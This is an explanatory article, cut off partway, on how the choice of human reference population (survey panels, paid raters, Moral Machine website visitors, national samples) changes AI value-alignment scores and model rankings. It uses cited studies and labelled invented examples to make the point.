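# How the Choice of Human Reference Population Changes AI Value-Alignment Scores

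## How a group of people becomes part of an alignment score

AI value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. To measure it, researchers usually ask a system questions that people have also answered, for example about politics, moral dilemmas or which of two chatbot replies is better. They then compute an alignment score, which measures how closely the system's answers or choices match those of a chosen group of people, called the reference population. This group may be a national survey sample, a few hundred paid online workers, a handful of experts or whoever visited a website. Because people disagree about values, the same system can score high with one group and low with another.

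The published claim is often about a wider group, such as "humans" or "users in Japan". This wider group is the target population, and the people who answered the questions may not resemble it.

### The general form of the score

Most alignment scores have the same four parts: the system's answer to a question, a human reference answer to the same question, a distance between the two, and an average over all questions. If the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as the question allows), then

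score(model, group) = average over questions of [1 − distance(model's answer, group's answer)]

and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a score of this kind on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey. They represent each "answer" as a distribution over the options. For a group, this is the share of respondents who picked each option; for a language model, it is the probability the model assigns to each. They compare the two using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Dividing by N − 1, where N is the number of options, keeps the result between 0 and 1. They chose this distance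 because survey options usually have an order. If every person answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than a model that always picks "not at all", but under a distance that ignores order, both models would be equally far from them.

Other teams use different measures to compare model and human answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses total variation, which ignores the order of the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of language models with Asian public opinion, reports the Wasserstein distance and two alternatives. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer about a value to "agree" or "disagree" and computes an F1 score, a standard measure of overlap between two sets of labels. All of these measures use the human answer to every question, so changing the reference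 group can change the score even if the model stays the same. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged this, describing alignment as an "inherently subjective quantity that depends on who it is measured against".

### Where people enter the number

Researchers construct the group's answer through a series of decisions, and each decision can change which people that answer represents.

Researchers who compute an alignment score either start from a stated target population or leave it unstated. Psychologists have a long record of leaving it unstated. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called the field's usual research subjects WEIRD, meaning from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to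 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Researchers then generalized from such samples to "people" or "humans", mostly without defending the generalization. Henrich and colleagues allowed that this can be safe if a trait varies little between populations or if the sample sits near the middle of the human range, but in their review WEIRD subjects were frequent outliers, including on fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning. They left personal values out of the review because psychologists had always expected values to differ between societies. The problem is therefore worse for alignment scores, because researchers who make claims about "human values" from a WEIRD sample assume uniformity in a domain where hardly anyone had assumed it before.

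Next comes the sampling frame, meaning the list or pool from which a study draws its people. The American Trends Panel covers the United States, so Santurkar and colleagues confined their conclusions to US populations. A frame can also be tiny. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared models with people on 500 moral scenarios, and three annotators judged each scenario, out of a pool of five who shared a broadly Central European background. (They say plainly that nobody should take the pool as culturally representative.)

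The recruitment platform determines which people in the frame take part. Shen and colleagues recruited 112 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had four people per country for each of four scenarios, so each of their seven national reference populations consists of sixteen people. The Moral Machine, a website with dilemmas about driverless cars, accepted responses from anyone who visited. The people who take part in a study are its rater pool, and they can differ from the target population in ways that nobody chose.

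Researchers then screen the participants. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) kept those who passed at least four of five attention checks. This is ordinary practice and removes careless clicking, but it may also remove slow readers or people working in a second language. Researchers may also exclude questions. Machidon and colleagues left out items that had no usable majority label. With three yes-or-no votes per item, a tie requires a missing answer, so this probably removed few items. In larger pools, such a rule can raise a score, because models do worst where people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed, but where people split about evenly, the average gap between the share of humans and the share of model answers rose to about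 0.3.

Researchers then weight the responses. If a survey reached too few young men, for example, they can count each one who answered slightly more. The group's answer is the total weight of the people who chose an option divided by the total weight of everyone who answered. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) computes subgroup answers this way for the World Values Survey, a large international survey. Weighting can correct an imbalance, but it can't add people who were never in the sample. When a study pools several countries, whether India and Canada should count equally or by population is a judgment call that researchers have to make.

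The last step is aggregation, which turns many answers into one reference answer. A study can use the mean, the majority answer or the full distribution, and the choice matters a good deal. Santurkar and colleagues examined OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (now retired), which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. The model looked highly representative of Democrats when compared with their most common answer, but not when compared with the full distribution of their answers, because Democrats disagree with one another.

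Comparing full answer distributions can also mislead. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. They shuffled the answer options to cancel the models' strong tendency to pick whichever option was labelled A. After this correction, models without instruction training spread their probability almost evenly over the options, whatever the question was. Such a model scores highest with whichever group is most evenly divided. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always splits 50–50 scores 1.0 with a group that splits 50–50 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90–10, and neither score reflects shared values. The same pattern appeared in the opinion data that Santurkar and colleagues had used, where people over 65 and widowed people, whom models seemed to represent badly,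 had the least evenly divided answers in their demographic categories. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, and instruction-trained models departed further from an even split, so the finding may not apply to current systems. It still shows that two groups' scores can differ solely because one group's answers are more evenly divided.

### An invented example

In this invented example, answers to one question range from 0 ("never acceptable") to 1 ("always acceptable"). The mean answer is 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Model X answers 0.7 and model Y answers 0.4. A model's score is 1 minus the distance between its answer and the group's mean, and a company calls a model "aligned" if it scores at least 0.8.

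| Reference population | Mean answer | Model X | Model Y | "Aligned" at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | X only |
| Group B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Y only |
| Pool, half A and half B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | both |
| Pool, 70% A and 30% B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | X only |

Across the table, changing the reference group changes the scores, the ranking of the models, and the verdict. X's score drops from 0.90 with group A to 0.60 with group B, and X ranks above the other model only with A. The verdict depends on the threshold as well as the score. With the equal pool, both models pass, although each misses half of the people by 0.4.

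When exactly does the ranking flip? Write x and y for the two models' answers, with x the larger, and m for the mean answer of the reference population. X scores higher when it lies closer to m:

|x − m| < |y − m|

Squaring both sides and cancelling m² gives x² − 2xm < y² − 2ym, which rearranges to x² − y² < 2m(x − y). Dividing by x − y, which is positive, leaves

m > (x + y) / 2

So X beats Y exactly when the reference mean lies above the midpoint of the two models, here 0.55. Two groups rank the models differently only if their means fall on opposite sides of that midpoint, however far apart the means are. Groups with means of 0.6 and 1.0 both favour X, while groups with means of 0.54 and 0.56 produce opposite rankings, each by a margin of 0.86 to 0.84. If group A makes up a share w of a mixed pool, the mean is 0.3 + 0.5w, and X leads whenever w exceeds one half. With many questions, each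 question has its own midpoint and the score differences add up, so a group with strong leanings on a few questions can reverse the overall ranking.

Changing the reference group can reverse which of two models scores higher. In the tables of Santurkar and colleagues, the small model text-ada-001 scores higher than text-davinci-003 when compared with very conservative respondents (0.702 to 0.661) but lower when compared with very liberal ones (0.688 to 0.711). The models' answers are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes entirely from the change of group. Shen and colleagues report a larger swing, with Deepseek-r1 scoring higher than Gemma2-9b for American participants (0.504 to 0.451) but lower for Canadians (0.468 to 0.649). This reversal is harder to attribute to the group alone because the prompts named the country, which may have changed the models' answers, and because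 chance could have had a large effect with only sixteen people per country.

### The mean person and each person

The table scores a model against the group's mean. Scoring it against each person separately and averaging the results can give a different score. Suppose everybody in group A answers 0.8 and everybody in group B answers 0.3. In the equal pool the mean is 0.55, an answer nobody gave, and both models score 0.85 against it. Scored person by person, each model gets 0.9 with half of the people and 0.6 with the other half. The average is 0.75, so both models now fail the company's threshold.

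The person-by-person score can never exceed the score against the mean, since people who lie on opposite sides of the model cancel out in a mean and do not cancel out in an average of distances. The ranking can change as well. Take five people, three of whom answer 0.4 and two of whom answer 1.0. Their mean is 0.64, and against it X wins by 0.94 to 0.76. Person by person, X averages 0.70 and Y averages 0.76, because Y agrees exactly with the majority. (Squared distances would prevent this flip: averaging over persons then adds the same penalty, the variance of the group, to every model.)

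*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared models' ratings of moral content with those of two human annotators. On equality, the models' median rating had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.29 with the first annotator, 0.19 with the second, and 0.38 with the mean of the two. The headline figure for equality therefore depends on which human reference is used, although the paper concludes that its headline figures do not.

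### The human agreement ceiling

The five invented people average 0.64 when scored against one another, pair by pair. Model Y's 0.76 is higher than that, and it is also the highest score any single answer could reach with this group. Model Y therefore has no room to improve, though a reader who sees only "0.76 out of 1" will suppose that it could gain another 0.24.

The human agreement ceiling is the score that members of the reference population reach against one another, and a model's raw score means little without it. When scores are correlations, researchers often estimate the ceiling by splitting the raters into two random halves, averaging each half's ratings, and correlating the two sets of averages. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) did this for the emotions that pictures evoke. The best model reached at least 98% of the ceiling for disgust, sadness, joy and valence (how pleasant a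 picture is), but only 56–68% for arousal (how stirring it is). Human agreement was also lowest for arousal, so without the ceiling, readers might have blamed noisy ratings for the model's poor result there.

There are several possible ceilings, and Wan and colleagues compute two. The first is the average correlation between each rater and the mean of all the others, which measures how well a typical person does. The second is the correlation that a perfect predictor of the group's mean could reach, given an estimate of the noise left in that mean. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored language learners' speech. Two raters agreed with each other at 0.39 on average, a single rater agreed with the consensus at about 0.6, and a perfect predictor of the consensus could have reached 0.99. A machine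 that scored 0.7 would therefore do better than a typical rater but fall well short of a perfect predictor.

Comparing a model's agreement with the annotators' majority label to the annotators' agreement with one another makes the model look better than it is. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. If every item had three yes-or-no votes, pairwise agreement of 88.1% implies that about 18% of the items split two to one, and that an annotator sided with the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% is slightly too high as a benchmark because each annotator's own vote helps to make the majority, but the models probably still score somewhat below a typical annotator.

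A model can sometimes match a human sample better than two halves of that sample match each other. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared model predictions with a real survey that the researchers split in half many times. For mean answers, the halves correlated at 0.98 and a model without special training reached 0.71, a real shortfall. For ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35, and one of the models correlated with a half at 0.47. This is possible because each half contains sampling noise and the model's prediction does not. The limit for a noise-free prediction is the square root of the split-half correlation, here about 0.59.

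The ceiling also depends on the rater pool. It rises with the number of raters because larger pools have steadier means. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the reliability of a single person's rating of how safe a street looks at 0.138. By the standard formula, the highest correlation a model could reach is then about 0.37 with one rating per picture and about 0.91 with thirty. The person-to-person ceiling is also higher in groups whose members agree more. Changing the reference population therefore changes both the score and the ceiling, so raw scores from two groups are hard to compare unless each is reported with its own ceiling.

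### When the choice is hidden

The decisions above are all legitimate, and most have several defensible options. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in design or analysis that could reasonably have gone another way and that can change the result. Which observations to exclude is one of their examples. To show how such choices can produce false findings, they ran a real experiment with 20 students and got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than hearing another song. In simulations with no true effect, a researcher who used four common freedoms got at least one significant result 61% of the time, compared with the nominal 5%. They argued that ambiguity about the right choice and a desire to find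 a result are enough to cause this, without any bad faith.

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that even a researcher who runs only one sensible analysis can get a misleading result, if different data would have led them to choose a different and equally sensible one. The same can happen with alignment scores. For example, a company might have answers from American and Indian raters and see that its model scores higher with the Americans. It reports the American score because the product will launch in America first. That is a good reason, but if the model had scored higher with the Indian raters, the company could have reported that score with equally good reason, because it has many users in India.

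The parallel is inexact because Simmons and colleagues were concerned with findings of effects that do not exist. A model's scores with American and Indian raters can both be correct, since they measure alignment with different groups. The error is treating either score as a measure of alignment with humans in general.

A choice of reference population is hidden when readers cannot tell who the people were, or cannot tell that the researchers had another reasonable group available and how using it would have changed the result. Describing the rater pool fixes only the first problem, because a team can describe its pool fully and still have scored three groups and reported only one. The usual proposal for the second problem is preregistration, a public record of the study design made before the results are in. Many papers omit even basic details about the pool. Among the alignment papers with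 human rater pools that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed, 77% did not state how many raters there were.

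## The Moral Machine: website visitors as the standard for "human" preferences

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. Its makers wanted to know what the public expects of such cars, and they were open about who had taken part. Since 2023, other researchers have nonetheless treated these visitors as a stand-in for humanity, using their answers as the human baseline for language models' alignment scores.

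### The experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included babies, executives, homeless people and pets.

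The dilemmas tested nine factors. Six concerned the characters: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two for each character factor and one wholly random, and the site set the situational factors at random each time. An old man was therefore as likely to be jaywalking as a child was, so the researchers could separate the effect of age from the effect of breaking the law.

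The site could generate about 26 million different dilemmas, far too many to study one by one. Awad and colleagues instead computed an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For age,

effect of age = Pr(survival if young) − Pr(survival if old)

and the worldwide value is 0.49. In a dilemma about age, the visitor has to save exactly one of the two groups, so the two chances add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that the younger group survived about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. A value of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and a value of 1 that the young always survived. The visitors' other two strong preferences were for saving humans rather than pets and for saving more lives rather than fewer.

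The average doesn't show how far people disagree. The effect would be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always saved the young and everybody else ignored age, or if every visitor saved the young about three times in four. This ambiguity matters when a language model takes the place of a visitor.

### Who came to the website

The visitors selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues admitted that their sample might not match the population of any country. They argued that it would have been nearly impossible to get nationally representative samples in so many countries, each large enough to test nine factors. They guessed that the visitors resemble the internet-connected, technology-minded people who are interested in driverless cars and may be the first to use them. That might be a fair reference population for a company selling to early adopters, but it is a poor one for a claim about humans in general.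 The team warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

According to *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a methods form that accompanied the paper, the site gathered the data between June 2016 and December 2017. About 586,000 users gave demographic information, and 27% of them were women. The other three-quarters of participants did not give this information, so their make-up is unknown.

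Such an imbalance seems to change the measured preferences only slightly. Awad and colleagues examined the 492,921 visitors who had answered an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Each of these characteristics changed each preference by less than 0.1. For example, men's preference for saving female characters was 0.06 weaker than women's. Raising the share of women from 27% to 50% would therefore increase the worldwide preference for saving female characters by only about 0.014 (0.06 × 0.23). When the team split the visitors in two by each characteristic, both halves leaned the same way on all nine factors.

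This result is reassuring about the traits the survey covered, among visitors who chose to answer it. It can't show what people who would never visit such a site would have chosen. The team also split respondents by one characteristic at a time, so it could have missed a reversal in a narrower group, such as older religious women.

### Differences between countries

Country made more difference than demographics did. The team compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, whose samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. The country with the largest sample supplied close to a fifth of all participants. If its respondents answered as many dilemmas per person as those in the country with the smallest sample, their answers would carry over 4,000 times as much weight in a worldwide pool of decisions.

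Awad and colleagues described each country by its nine effects and grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Visitors from the Eastern cluster had much weaker preferences for saving the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status, while visitors from the Southern cluster had stronger ones. Southern visitors also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. Visitors from all three clusters shared a weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for saving people who obey the law.

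Visitors from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and in poorer countries with weaker institutions they were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The direction of a preference rarely changed between countries, although visitors favoured female characters in nearly all countries rather than in every one.

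Awad and colleagues also measured how much each country's preferences differed from those of the United States, and found a correlation of 0.49 with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey. They took this as evidence that the data are sound despite the self-selection, since pure noise would not correlate with an independent survey. The correlation is better evidence for the differences between countries than for each country's measured preferences. If visitors everywhere differ from their compatriots in the same way, every country's measurement could be wrong even if the countries are ranked correctly.

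If a model copied the preferences of American visitors exactly, it would differ from visitors from any other country as much as American visitors do. Given the correlation, the model's alignment would tend to fall with a country's cultural distance from the United States. A researcher who tested the model only against Americans would find perfect alignment and miss this decline.

### The objection to the forced choice

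Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the website created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. A visitor who thought that age should not count still had to kill either a child or an old man. Equal treatment is also a common legal and ethical standard. For example, the German Ethics Commission's rules for driverless cars forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age.

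In their main study, Bigman and Gray put simplified versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to resemble the national populations on age, gender and ethnicity. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of those who had only two options, 87.7% saved women over men, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it for men and women. About 80% of the people given that option chose it for children and elderly people, although the preference for the young had been one of the three strongest in the original experiment.

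The half without the third option gave answers close to those of the Moral Machine's visitors. This matters because it helps to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the sample. Paid American and British participants answered the forced choice much as the self-selected visitors had, and adding one answer option changed the result far more than changing the people did. (The comparison covers only two Western countries, where one would expect the smallest differences from a site with many Western visitors.)

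In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that only the third option did not mention killing. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as one that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had run a second study to address this, in which the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But the new wording reduced the share choosing equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and a slight majority now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

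The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who, after a session, used optional sliders to set their preference for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. For age, the most common setting was not the midpoint, which confirmed these visitors' preference for the young. For gender and fitness, where the original preferences were weak, the most common setting was the midpoint. The only clear mismatch was for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

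Each slider started at the site's estimate of that visitor's preference, which probably pulled the answers towards the visitor's earlier choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that visitors had moved, but those visitors may still have stayed close to the starting point. The two sides now largely agree on status and gender, but not on age. Their studies differ in sample, wording and answer format, so nobody can say which of these explains the disagreement.

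The dispute matters for any model scored against the original dilemmas, because a model that ignores age and gender will look misaligned with "human preferences" even if most people would endorse its policy when given the chance.

### From public opinion to a yardstick for language models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, used the visitors' answers to score four models of that year: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Takemoto generated 50,000 crash dilemmas by the original procedure, described them in words, and had each model pick one of the two outcomes (GPT-4 received only 10,000 because of the cost). The same statistical method then gave each model nine effects of its own, and the score was the Euclidean distance between these and the worldwide human effects:

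distance = √[ sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)² ]

Here a lower number means closer alignment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the visitors, and PaLM 2 was the farthest away.

Part of PaLM 2's distance may have had little to do with values. The model had a slight tendency to save the smaller group, but when Takemoto asked for reasons, it often gave the false explanation that its choice would kill fewer people. The distance measure doesn't distinguish different preferences from misread questions, and it leaves out refusals. Llama 2 gave valid answers to only about 80% of the dilemmas, and a larger version answered so few that Takemoto dropped it from the results.

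Takemoto named the use of worldwide preferences as a limitation, because it ignored the cultural differences that the original experiment had found. The follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models, kept the same worldwide standard, and again named it as a key limitation. Distances from the visitors' preferences ranged from about 0.6 for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to about 2.0 for two small Gemma 2 models. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to the visitors (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Updates did not reliably reduce the distance, which doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Newer systems have since replaced all of these models. The size trend was also measured only against the average website visitor, so larger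 models may not have been closer to visitors from Japan, for example.

Both studies found that models often lean the same way as the visitors but more strongly. GPT-4's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones exceeded 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the visitors. Takemoto described the models as more uncompromising than humans, but the data do not quite show this. A worldwide effect of 0.6 combines the choices of people who always save the larger group, each of whom would have an effect of 1, with those of people who don't. A consistent model will therefore look extreme beside a divided population even if it is no more rigid than many of the people in it.

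Extreme preferences also distort comparisons between countries. If a model's preference is stronger than that of any country, it will lie closest to the country with the strongest preference. Individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving the larger group, so a model that nearly always saves the larger group will look more aligned with them on that factor, regardless of why it does so.

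The worldwide effects also allow a rough calculation of what equal treatment would cost a model. Rounded, they are about 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender. Suppose that a model matched the visitors perfectly on the other five factors and ignored these four. Its distance would be

√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = √0.39 ≈ 0.62

which is about the distance of the best of the 52 models. A model could thus follow the policy that most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred on these four factors and score no better than GPT-4, which favoured the young and the law-abiding and had a slight preference for overweight people.

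### Comparing models with countries

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) replaced the single worldwide standard with the preferences of the 130 countries. Their dataset, MultiTP, contains 460 dilemmas in 107 languages, each with the two options in both orders. They tested 19 models, from GPT-3 to models from mid-2024, and began each reply themselves so that the model had to choose. The misalignment score uses only the six factors about the characters. For each factor, the preference is a share between 0 and 1, such as the share of dilemmas in which the model saved the younger group. The score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six shares and the human ones, and it ranges from 0 to √6 (about 2.45).

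The human data are grouped by country and the model's answers by language, so the team had to connect the two. For a country with several languages, they averaged the misalignment scores of those languages, weighted by the number of speakers. For a model's overall score, they weighted all languages by their speakers worldwide. This changes who counts as "human", because a country's influence here depends on how many people speak its languages rather than on how many of its people had visited a website, as in the two earlier studies.

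Only three models had an overall misalignment score below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. English did worse than three of the other languages even though an American company made the model. For most models, the number of people who speak a language had almost no relation to the score.

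The gap between 0.38 and 0.68 is large, but it does not measure the effect of the reference population alone, because the model's own choices also change with the language of the question. Within this design, the cleanest test would compare countries that share a language, since the model's answers would be the same for each and any difference in score would come from the people. Even this test would not capture differences in dialect, because the translations do not distinguish Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Spain.

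Distances from different studies are not comparable either. On MultiTP, a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.245 per factor, measured in shares. When the two groups' chances of being spared add up to 1, a change in the share changes the effect by twice as much, so this gap equals 0.49 in the effect. In the study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the same distance over nine factors corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.2 in the effect.

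The rankings also differ. GPT-4o mini had a distance of 0.9 to 1.0 in the larger study, far better than the small Gemma 2 models at about 2.0. In Jin and colleagues' results, it came last of 19 models, behind the same Gemma 2 models, largely because it tended to choose the same side every time. Both teams used decisions from the same website, but their languages, prompts, factors and country weights differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal comes from the change in the human standard.

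Jin and colleagues also altered four open models to refuse less often, and the altered models matched the visitors' preferences more closely. Newer models had often declined to choose between people on sensitive grounds such as gender. The original website didn't let visitors decline, so the standard based on their answers doesn't include refusals, although many people might also have refused.

### Four countries and two invented models

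Researchers now use data from the crash dilemmas as a standard for other machines too. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked language models to control a robot and decide whom it should help first. In separate scenarios, the models chose between three residents with dementia and one, a child and a grandparent, and a chief executive and a homeless patient. The human reference was the Moral Machine's data on preferences for saving more people, the young and people of high status in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to decisions about whom to help first.

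The country values come from the Moral Machine's public data portal, which rescales each effect across 117 countries:

scaled value = (country's effect − weakest effect) / (strongest effect − weakest effect)

The country with the weakest effect among the 117 gets 0, and the country with the strongest gets 1. The table also places two invented models on this scale. Model P scores 0.6 for saving many, 0.6 for saving the young and 0.5 for saving people of high status. Model Q scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively.

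| Reference population | Many | Young | High status | Distance of P | Distance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Equal pool of the four | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Model P's distance from Japan, for example, is √(0.60² + 0.32² + 0.13²), or about 0.69, almost eight times its distance from the United States. P is better aligned with American and Mexican visitors, and Q with Chinese and Japanese visitors. If "aligned" means a distance of at most 0.2, each model passes in two countries and fails in the other two. Both fail against the equal pool, where P looks slightly better than Q. A reader who saw only the pooled result would think both models were mediocre and similar in quality.

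These numbers make the differences between people look larger than they are. Japan's value of 0.00 for saving many means that its visitors had the weakest such preference of the 117 countries, but on balance they still preferred to save the larger group. For example, if the original effects for saving many ran from 0.40 in the weakest country to 0.60 in the strongest, Japan's effect would be 0.40 and that of the United States would be 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.20, or about 0.54. Japanese visitors would then have saved the larger group 70% of the time and American visitors about 77%, so the scaled gap of 0.68 would represent a difference of about seven percentage points.

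The scaling can even change which country a model is closer to, because it gives every factor the same range. In the table P is slightly closer to China than to Japan. Suppose that countries in fact differ twice as much on age as on the other two factors, with a range of 0.4 instead of 0.2. In the original units P would then lie about 0.22 from China and 0.18 from Japan, and the order would flip. The end points matter too. If a country with little more than a hundred respondents happens to mark one end of the range, the noise in its estimate shifts the scaled values of all the others. (A value of 0.5 marks the halfway point between the two ends. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median country, but the two coincide only if countries are spread evenly around the middle.)

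### Distance, direction and order

Some measures of alignment check only the direction of a preference, not its strength. All the ranked countries lean towards saving larger groups, the young and people of high status. P and Q lie between the weakest and the strongest country on every factor, so they lean the same way. Each model therefore agrees with every country on all three factors. The two models tie, and the choice of country does not affect the score. With all nine factors, a few differences would probably return, since the preference for women does not hold in every country, but they would be far smaller than those in the distance scores.

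The appropriate measure depends on the claim. A developer who says that a model shares the human preference for saving more lives needs to compare only the direction of the preference, and the claim would hold for almost any choice of visitors. If the claim is that a model decides as people in Japan would, the developer must also compare the strength of the preference, and the result depends heavily on the reference population.

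The direction of a preference can still distinguish models. In the American status dilemmas of Ng and Kasneci, DeepSeek R1 chose the high-status person 3% of the time on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90% of the time. Visitors to the original website favored high-status people in its dilemmas, so by that standard only Gemini's preference has the right direction. But when visitors could set their preferences with sliders, social status was the factor on which they asked for equal treatment. If equal treatment means choosing each person half of the time, DeepSeek is off by 47 percentage points and Gemini by 40, so neither looks aligned.

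For their main result, Ng and Kasneci tested whether a model favours an option more often in the countries where visitors had the stronger preference for it. They did not use distances because the scaled human values and the models' choice rates are in different units. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of country pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A model that answers identically for every country scores 0, even if its answers are close to the worldwide average. This is a demanding test of adaptation to different populations, and a model could fail it while matching one particular country well.

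Over 57,600 decisions, the four models together reached a τ of only 0.086. Mistral Large did best at 0.315, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 scored −0.051. Newer models had overtaken all four by the time the audit appeared in 2026. In nearly half of the results on choosing between a larger and a smaller group, a model gave the same answers for all four countries. Outputs for the United States and Mexico followed the expected order without contradicting the local preference in about 31% of cases, compared with about 18% for China and Japan. Part of this advantage was luck, because models that almost always chose the larger group matched the countries with a stronger preference for it without adapting to any country.

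The audit can't separate the effect of country from that of language, since each country's questions were in its own language. It also used only one scenario for each combination of setting and factor, and the option that visitors tend to favour always came first. Ng and Kasneci found that lowering all the choice rates by a fixed amount hardly changed the result, but this is a weaker check than testing both orders.

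Telling a model only which country it was in did not raise τ overall. Adding examples of local tendencies and asking the model to reason raised it to 0.319. Ng and Kasneci had written those examples from the same country values that they used for scoring, so the improvement partly reflects how well a model follows a hint about the answer. But on the choice between saving many and saving few, the share of outputs that followed the countries' order fell from 46% to 25% with the hint.

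## National surveys: which countries, and who within them

The Moral Machine's visitors selected themselves. National value surveys avoid this problem by drawing people at random from the population, and interviewers often question them at home. AI researchers most often use the World Values Survey, which has covered family, religion, politics and morality since 1981, with its seventh round running from 2017 to 2022. Random sampling makes it much clearer whom a country's average answer represents, but researchers still must decide which countries to include, how much weight to give each, and whether to examine groups within them.

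### The "Which Humans?" study

AI researchers often report that a language model gives "human-like" answers. Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* (2023) that these reports rarely specify which humans. They gave the World Values Survey to an OpenAI model, which they call only "GPT", and collected 1,000 answers to each question to approximate a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared the model with 94,278 people from 65 nations on 262 variables.

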